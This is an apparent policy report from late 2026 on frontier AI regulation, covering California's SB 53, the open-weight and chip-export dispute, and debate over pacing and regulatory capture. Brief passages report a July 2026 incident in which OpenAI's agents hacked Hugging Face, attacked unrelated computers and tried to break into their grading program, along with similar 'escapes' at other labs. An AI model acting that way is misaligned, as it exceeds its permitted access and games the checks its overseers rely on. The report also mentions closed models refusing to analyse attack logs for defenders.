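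### What developers did once rules applied

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so the record of compliance is short. Published safety frameworks are a poor measure of the law's effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all had one before it passed. Anthropic complained in 2024 that some companies still had no such policy and that others were vague about theirs. The law probably changed more for those companies. It also made it harder for companies that already had frameworks to drop them quietly.

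The July 2026 incident exposed a gap in California's SB 53, which treats a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or injury. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's. According to The Next Web, none of these events triggered the state's disclosure rules, and OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack voluntarily. Legislators had responded to the bill's opponents by limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. A year later, OpenAI was asking the state to cover near misses.

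Voluntary disclosure is evidence of good conduct, but the public can't tell whether other companies had similar incidents and kept quiet. OpenAI also had a reason to speak first, because Hugging Face might have discovered and announced the attack itself.

OpenAI also decided on its own to pause training and slow its work on Astra. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, so a developer that promises a pause in its framework can be legally required to pause. Beyond that, the law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

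In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 warned that developers might withhold products from California. Representative Zoe Lofgren cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, and OpenAI repeated her warning in its own letter. SB 53 is a much milder law, so developers' response to it can't show whether the warning about SB 1047 was right. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in 2026 that developers release the same models everywhere, which suggests that disclosure requirements alone do not lead developers to withhold products from a state.

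Enforcement has hardly had time to begin. The duties in New York and Illinois do not apply yet. The EU has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, and The Next Web reports that a team of 36 people handles enforcement there.

California's emergency services office must publish its first summary of incident reports by 1 January 2027. The summary will combine the reports and remove names, so it may show the number of reported incidents but not which developers reported them. Developers' risk assessments of models they use internally will also stay confidential.

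## Why did AI companies split over open-weight models and chip exports?

Most companies took the side that suited their business. Sellers of chips and cloud capacity, along with start-ups that use open-weight models, opposed limits on those models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, refused to join them. OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less neatly, because both signed the letter against limits even though they sell mostly closed models. By December 2026 the government had imposed no general limits on open-weight models, had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and had punished nobody for distillation.

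### What Washington threatened

The dispute began in mid-July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a lower price. Some officials then revived plans to limit the use of Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four measures that the administration had considered a year earlier:

- putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, which would cut off American access to their models without a licence
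- publishing a security advisory to discourage companies from using the models
- letting American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the government's powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had stopped all four, but some of them had since left.

On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Kratsios had promised in April to act against "industrial-scale" distillation, according to PBS (2026).

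Limits on Chinese models would have eased the price pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, called the two companies a "duopoly" that wanted the government to eliminate open competitors. An unnamed source told Axios that leading developers or their allies brought officials an idea for a ban every three to five months. The source named no company, so outsiders can't check the claim.

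### What each business would be expected to want

The table gives predictions based only on how each kind of company earns money.

| Business | Limits on open-weight models | Limits on distillation | Limits on chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller (Nvidia) | **Oppose:** more models mean more demand for chips | **Oppose broad limits:** they would mean fewer models | **Oppose:** they close off a large market |
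| Cloud owner (Microsoft, Amazon, Google) | **Oppose:** it can charge for hosting any model | **Mixed:** it hosts both closed models and cheaper ones that may copy them | **Favour if chips are scarce:** Chinese buyers compete for them |
| Company that gives models away to sell something else (Meta) | **Oppose:** limits could cover its own releases | **Mildly oppose:** copying costs it little | **Favour if chips are scarce** |
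| Closed-model seller (OpenAI, Anthropic) | **Favour:** free models hold down its prices | **Favour:** followers copy its know-how | **Favour:** fewer chips slow down Chinese rivals |
| Start-up that buys models | **Oppose:** it would have to pay more | **Oppose if they remove cheap models** | **Little at stake** |

Some companies belong in several rows. Google owns a cloud, designs chips, sells the closed Gemini models and gives away the smaller Gemma models.

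### The case for open weights

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published on 24 July, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The 25 companies and organisations that signed it at launch included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its cloud.

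The signatories argued that open models let a hospital or factory use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Competition then spreads from models to chips, cloud services and applications.

They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't recall a model after release and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix more faults in a model they can examine. If a few closed models served everyone, one failure or break-in could affect a large part of the economy.

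Nvidia had a recent example of open models helping defenders. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face that month, closed commercial models refused, for security reasons, to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models on its own computers, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. This is good evidence that defenders need access to models that will do such work, but weaker evidence that the weights must be public, since a closed developer could have given a verified defender special access.

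The letter's comparison with open-source software also has limits. Hindustan Times points out that anyone can read open-source code, while an open-weight model usually comes without its training data or training method. Outsiders can test and modify the model but can't easily see why it behaves as it does.

The signatories defended distillation as a general technique and supported "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. They did not mention China, Moonshot or chip exports, so a company could sign and still support sanctions on a Chinese developer that had broken the law.

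The newly formed Little Tech Association wrote separately to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios on behalf of nearly 200 start-ups and other companies. Unlike the larger letter, this one was openly about Chinese models. The Next Web reports that the association asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which it said would cripple the next generation of American companies. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* describes the letter as the first coordinated effort by start-ups on the issue.

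The start-ups' support for open models is the easiest position to explain. Suppose a start-up earns $2 million a year and spends $1 million on a closed model. If an open model does the same work for 70% less, the start-up saves $700,000, which could decide whether it survives.

### Anthropic's reply

In a response Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

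Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its best model in secret, so it hardly matters whether American companies can download its other models. His second fear was that criminals or terrorists would use a capable model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Banning American businesses from using open models would not stop them, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He proposed three other measures:

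1. **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other ways around the rules.
2. **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow, which weakens the chip controls.
3. **Mandatory safety tests.** Amodei repeated his June call for mandatory tests before release and applied it to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt.

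He agreed with the letter that open models widen access, increase competition in some uses and give customers more control, but he disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus from common materials, while defenders would need years to produce and distribute a vaccine.

Nvidia's best example comes from cybersecurity and Amodei's from biology, so both could be right. Defenders can sometimes fix software within hours, but they can't vaccinate a country that quickly. Tests before release could show whether a model gives useful help with biological weapons, but not fully settle whether releasing it would help attackers more than defenders, because that also depends on who uses the model and how prepared the defenders are.

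Each proposal has a practical weakness. Amodei accepted that effective testing would have to be global and would need China's cooperation. On chips, he argued that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American hardware. According to Hindustan Times, Zhipu says it trained GLM-5.2 only on Huawei chips, which suggests that a Chinese developer can produce a strong model without Nvidia. But GLM-5.2 trailed the leading American models, so it doesn't contradict Amodei's claim.

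The proposals would also help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow Chinese competitors, and Nvidia would bear much of the cost of the chip controls. A Bloomberg columnist in Mint described Amodei's post as part of a trend of AI companies deflecting the White House's anger onto one another. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg warned that curbs on Chinese AI risked "regulatory capture", a position that protects Meta's own open models.

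### Companies that fit the predictions badly

Anthropic publicly rejected a ban, which is surprising because Amodei admitted that one "would protect US AI companies from competition". If his only aim were to protect Anthropic's sales, he could have kept quiet and let officials act. His statement also makes it harder for the company to ask for a ban later.

But what Amodei supports could have nearly the same effect as a ban. He didn't specify how the government should punish distillation. If the government put Moonshot on the Entity List, American companies could lose access to Kimi K3 even without a law against open weights. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied privately to restrict Chinese open models. Anthropic could do this without contradicting Amodei, since he denied seeking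 a ban on open-weight models as a category.

OpenAI looks more inconsistent because it signed the letter, though not at launch. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. But OpenAI also told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and that it wanted a national framework for evaluating new models, and it has released an open-weight model of its own. The letter was broad enough for OpenAI to sign without giving up its opposition to distillation or its interest in limits on Chinese rivals.

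Google also signed the letter over the weekend after it appeared. Its cloud business gives it a reason to support open models, but not necessarily a strong one. Suppose Google earns $6 after costs from a customer who uses Gemini and $0.50 from one who uses an open model on its cloud. Each customer who switches from Gemini to an open model would cost Google $5.50, which it would need 11 new open-model customers to recover. Google may have signed because it expected few Gemini customers to switch, wanted to protect Gemma, or saw no benefit in staying out.

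Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) shows that the list had grown to more than 270 names by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic but also hosts other companies' models. SpaceX sells the closed Grok models but also owns Anysphere, whose programming model Composer 2 is based on a version of Kimi. Dividing companies into "open" and "closed" would miss the commercial reasons both had to sign.

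A signature is weak evidence of what a company wanted, because signing did not commit it to release a model, cut a price or stop lobbying. By the time OpenAI signed, companies were being criticized for not signing, so even one that wanted limits had a reason to join.

As a made-up example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a closed-model seller privately wants limits on open models. Suppose also that sellers that don't want limits sign 90% of the time, and those that want them sign 60% of the time to avoid criticism.

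chance that a signatory wants limits = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%

chance that a non-signatory wants limits = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%

OpenAI's signature moves the estimate by only 10 points, while Anthropic's refusal moves it by 30, so the refusal is stronger evidence. It also drew a hostile response from Sacks, who, Mint reports, told the industry to watch the company "like a hawk". But a company could refuse either to protect its profits or because it thought the letter's safety claims were wrong, which is the reason Amodei gave, so the refusal alone does not show which motive Anthropic had.

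A company's spending is harder to fake than its public statements. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October. Anthropic has given up some revenue to make distillation harder, which supports its claim to care about the problem, though it also has a commercial reason to stop others from copying its models. A comparable test for OpenAI would be whether it releases the weights of a model close to its best.

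### What the government had decided by December 2026

| Issue | What Nvidia wanted | What Anthropic wanted | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | No premature restrictions | Mandatory tests for capable models, open or closed | Voluntary federal tests for closed models only; no general limits on open ones |
| Distillation | Narrow action against unlawful copying | A crackdown on industrial-scale operations | Accusations and proposed laws, but no sanctions |
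| Chip sales to China | Permission to sell H200 and newer Blackwell chips | No sales of powerful chips | Case-by-case licences for H200s, though Nvidia has stopped shipping them; no permission for Blackwell; new limits on rented chips |

On 4 August, White House officials told American developers that open-weight models would be exempt from testing under the administration's new safety framework. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* calls this a setback for Amodei. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework, which the White House doesn't plan to publish, says it does not restrict open models after release.

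The letter may not have caused the decision, which came 11 days later. Officials had rejected similar limits a year earlier, and Trump was due to meet China's president within two months. A voluntary programme was also a poor tool for controlling Chinese developers, who have little reason to seek the US government's approval.

Officials have since looked for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use a Chinese model. The government itself has used an Alibaba model on a federal website to help people search proposed regulations.

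Stricter limits on Chinese models are most likely in federal purchasing. The government has already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, and two House committee chairs want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models linked to ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also bar models substantially derived from theirs, so an American start-up that built its product on Moonshot's Kimi could lose military customers.

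**Distillation.** According to a November Reuters report in Hindustan Times, officials had not punished any Chinese AI company, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions in July. Congress had not passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) called for it to do so. A milder bill from October would have a federal standards agency work with companies on voluntary defences (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

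Anthropic acted without waiting for a law. In October it said that new safeguards had cut by 90–99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that Anthropic asked other developers and cloud companies to do the same, because distillers would otherwise move to less protected models. Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action.

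Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. After months of his lobbying, Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists two conditions. Nvidia could sell China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, and the sales could not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. These terms partly protected American developers that compete for chips.

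Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Beijing had also restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. The sales were a small part of Nvidia's revenue, but Huang had once described China as a potential $50 billion market.

The administration moved closer to Anthropic's position with its November rule on rented chips. Katten reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Commerce Department to issue it. The rule exempts American-owned companies from new licence requirements in five countries if they file reports, which gives American cloud owners an advantage over local ones.

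Congress may tighten chip export controls further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how support for tighter controls increased in both parties because of reports about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. The Commerce Department has since blacklisted Megaspeed. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reports that, as of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment to the defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China. The version the House had passed contained no such ban, so negotiators still had to decide whether to include one.

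## Would the proposed safety rules shield the leading developers?

Some of the proposed rules would protect the leading developers, and others would shorten their lead. A rule's effect depends on whether a company that is catching up has to meet the same requirements, and on how easily it can find an approved evaluator. Nobody has yet proved regulatory capture, because Congress has passed none of these rules and the evidence about the companies' motives is mixed.

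### What the developers proposed

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to do this. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the employees disagreed about the details. One Google employee thought pacing might do more harm than good, but still preferred having a plan to responding in a panic during a crisis. A letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on developers to agree immediately on a pacing framework with outside verification, while governments worked on laws.

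Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
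3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law, so Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let them discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Dario Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for a federal law. The table draws on the passages quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

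| Principle | What the law would require | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally; public disclosure of serious incidents | The company, with outside evaluators or regulators seeing sensitive material |
| Testing | Tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other security risks; the government may block release, training or internal use | An agency or testers it licenses, under a defined procedure |
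| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's at every frontier company | Government staff or licensed private organisations |
| Waiting period | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future frontier models | An agency could extend the wait |
| Capability thresholds | No training or use of models above set capability levels without matching safety and security | A qualified agency, such as CAISI |

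The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. It would restrict research, but the developer could still sell the new model from the first day.

Other leaders backed the general idea more clearly than the details. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

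In November the leaders asked for different things. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass humans. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported a British call for a global agreement on human control. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was no way forward without regulation. None of them endorsed Amodei's five principles in these statements.

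Anthropic has adopted some measures voluntarily. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also waits 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to help with research on future models, except for safety work.

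Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

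### The case that this is regulatory capture

President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests "a bit of a Trojan horse" (TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). Their suspicion fits Stigler's theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

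White House adviser David Sacks argues that evaluations and audits are fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb and start-ups can't. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that a company's liability for accidents grows with the harm its products do, while the price of an audit doesn't. A large developer would therefore gain if Congress replaced liability with audits.

A more serious possibility is that the antitrust waiver could help developers form a cartel. To work, a cartel has to agree on a limit, detect members who cheat, and bring in companies that refuse to join. Amodei's plan could do all three. The waiver would let competitors discuss how fast each may develop AI, embedded evaluators would check that they kept to the limit, and a law would bind the rest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* compares this with American railways, which wanted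 freight rates published partly because that made secret discounts harder to hide.

Frontier developers compete largely by spending on better models, so a limit on progress could be as profitable for them as a limit on price cuts. Anthropic spent an estimated $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If a joint limit cut that spending by a third, the company would save nearly $2 billion in six months without falling behind rivals bound by the same limit. Customers would pay the same prices for models that improved more slowly.

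An exemption for small companies would not prevent such a cartel. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would limit competition, but his plan exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees. A cartel of large firms can work without the small ones as long as the small ones can't expand quickly.

Critics also point to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with congressional offices in September. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, and the Commerce Department would have to request it. The model would have to pose an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

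According to Hot Air, the draft defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. Together, these terms would cover more of Anthropic's competitors while making it hard for the government to stop Anthropic itself.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, still judged the federal standard too weak to justify overriding the states. Amodei took a different position in his November essay, writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second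 Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Are the evaluators independent?

Most accusations concern METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Amodei named it as a possible embedded evaluator. Critics have also listed ties between Anthropic's investors and groups that campaign for AI safety.

| Alleged tie | What supports it | How it bears on evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei | Confirmed. Karnofsky has publicly disclosed the marriage, and Anthropic hired him in 2025 | Links a grant-maker's co-founder to Anthropic; matters for METR only if the grant-maker funds it |
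| Open Philanthropy partly funds METR | Unconfirmed. The American Conservative gives no amount or date | Would be an indirect financial tie; METR says it takes no money from AI companies |
| Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator | Unconfirmed. The American Conservative gives no contract terms | Would be a direct financial tie |
| Dustin Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round and funds AI safety advocacy | Partly wrong. Anthropic's 2021 announcement names Jaan Tallinn as lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant | Concerns campaign groups, not evaluators |
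| Tallinn's donations support groups that spread an Anthropic researcher's resignation warning | Tallinn's investment is confirmed; Townhall gives no grant figures for these groups | Concerns campaign groups, not evaluators |

METR has published findings that were unwelcome to developers. Its August report on the Hugging Face incident found that OpenAI's agents had attacked unrelated computers and tried to break into the program grading them (The New Indian Express). METR has also questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report, although it agreed that the risk was low (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

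Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Thezvi reports that developers have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. These sources don't establish whether METR could resist pressure from a company that controls its access.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that a pay gap would also weaken evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model, have more power because the law places them inside the bank and regulators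 can impose heavy fines.

Amodei's November proposal addresses part of this criticism, because a law would require access and the government could supply or license the evaluators. It doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators or who would assign them to companies.

### Could the companies slow down without a law?

In a 13 September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and don't need anyone's permission. He thought they already had good commercial reasons to be careful, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits and customers prefer reliable models.

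Sacks is right that no law stops one company from slowing down. Anthropic has since done so, and Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption (Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Critics would have good reason to doubt a company that refused to take any costly step until Congress acted.

His argument is weaker for the industry as a whole. Google accounts for about a fifth of businesses' API use, so Anthropic and OpenAI are not really a duopoly. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay. As in Gan's model of a three-company race, a developer that slows down alone gives up part of its lead for little extra safety.

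Sacks told the companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits, though they are more open to cooperation such as joint safety testing.

A safety motive may not protect a broader agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Developers that agreed to train more slowly because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

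The legal risk may also discourage useful cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation could deter developers from testing models jointly or sharing information about dangers. In June 2026 he wrote that antitrust law might also prevent a coordinated pause (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

### Critics who want stricter rules

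Many critics of Amodei's proposals want more regulation, so their objections can't be dismissed as hostility to safety rules. Karpf thinks Amodei sincerely fears serious harm, but objects that his proposals all suit Anthropic and that the company could abandon them once they no longer did. Karpf would rather the Federal Trade Commission enforced existing law more aggressively. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

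Some politicians want to go much further. Representative Ro Khanna called for a pause on self-improving AI and for civil and criminal liability, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Lifland supports the evaluators and mandatory tests that Amodei proposes, but would also pause AI research while the United States negotiates with China.

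A ban on superintelligence would hurt Anthropic's future sales more than a 90-day wait would. Amodei's proposals could therefore benefit Anthropic by making a ban less likely, even if they gave it no advantage over competitors.

### Who would be covered, delayed and in charge?

In an August 2026 exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture. He argued that Anthropic designs its proposals to burden frontier companies and help challengers. The laws Anthropic has supported exempt small companies, the strictest tests apply to the most advanced models, and pacing would slow the leaders while others catch up.

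Frontier developers below the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 still have a few basic reporting duties, so Amodei exaggerated slightly when he said the law completely exempts companies below that threshold.

A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, goes further in sparing smaller firms. According to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would need yearly audits, but only "very large" ones would need continuous assessment by a licensed organisation. A very large developer has over $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. A start-up would be far below both figures.

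The 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft would cover more companies, but it might miss the ones that threaten the leaders most. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 were each trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The rules could therefore apply to a well-funded newcomer that uses ordinary methods but exempt a more efficient follower.

Sacks also worries about the many small models that businesses customise for their own use. A law would cover these only if it counted the compute someone else used to train the original model, so legislators could largely avoid this problem by clearly defining which compute counts.

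A waiting period, like a safety review before release, shortens the leader's head start only if followers don't also have to wait. Amodei's claim that followers would catch up is therefore right if the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, but not if it also applies to later models at the same level. His wording, a model with "significantly greater capabilities", suggests that followers would not have to wait, but leaves unclear what the model's capabilities should be compared with. His capability thresholds would probably bind followers too, because they would need the same safeguards as the leader when they reached the same level.

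Those thresholds could be especially difficult for open-weight developers, which can't cut off users who misuse a downloaded model. Amodei also supported testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, which is when they start to compete seriously with Claude. That may be sensible for safety, but it means the strictest tests would also apply to developers trying to catch up with the leaders.

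If an American law delayed only American research, Chinese developers would gain the most. Amodei estimates that the US leads them by at most six to 12 months in most cases. He wants chip controls to keep them from catching up, so his proposals would help American challengers more than foreign ones.

A shortage of evaluators could protect the leading developers even if the law exempted every small firm. In an example from amuse, only three firms may inspect bridges, and getting an appointment takes nine months. If AI evaluators were equally scarce, a developer that had just grown past a threshold might wait nine months for one. Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have evaluators in their offices, might wait much less.

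Officials could cause similar delays. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Amodei did ask for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department gives it a strong reason to want such a procedure, even if it does not want to exclude competitors.

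### Does regulation make markets more concentrated?

Some of the best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, both before and after the law took effect.

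One week after the law took effect, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%, but concentration among the vendors had risen by 17%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. To see how both can happen, suppose one vendor serves 60 websites and another serves 40. If they drop to 55 and 25, total use falls by 20%, but the larger vendor's share rises from 60% to 69%.

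The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, though the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely. Another study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), found larger effects on Google's app store. About a third of apps left, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

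Regulation can also increase competition. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) notes that the 1996 Telecommunications Act was meant to create competition in markets that had none. The Act required local telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they changed supplier, and US regulators extended this right to mobile phones in 2003. In *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011), Park found that in the seven months after the extension, average prices fell by about 1% for the smallest mobile plans, 5% for medium ones and 7% for the largest. She did not measure concentration, but a fall in market power should lower prices.

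Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that rules designed to limit monopoly could open AI markets in the same way, but their argument is legal and they don't measure any effect. The telephone case shows that regulation can open a market. Amodei's five principles, however, contain no rule that makes it easier to change supplier, so the case doesn't show what these proposals would do.

The GDPR results apply only partly to AI. Vendors of every size had to comply with the GDPR, but most of the proposed AI duties would apply to a few large developers. A website could also drop a small vendor in minutes, while a company that has built software around one AI model may need months to switch to another.

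Websites seem to have preferred vendors that looked safe under the new law, and AI customers could do the same despite the exemptions. A bank might insist on an audited AI model even if the safety rules did not require its supplier to have an audit. An exempt start-up would then have to pay for an audit or lose the bank's business.

Even a temporary effect could matter in AI. The overall rise in concentration among web vendors lasted about seven months, and many leads in AI capability last about that long.

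### What would prove capture?

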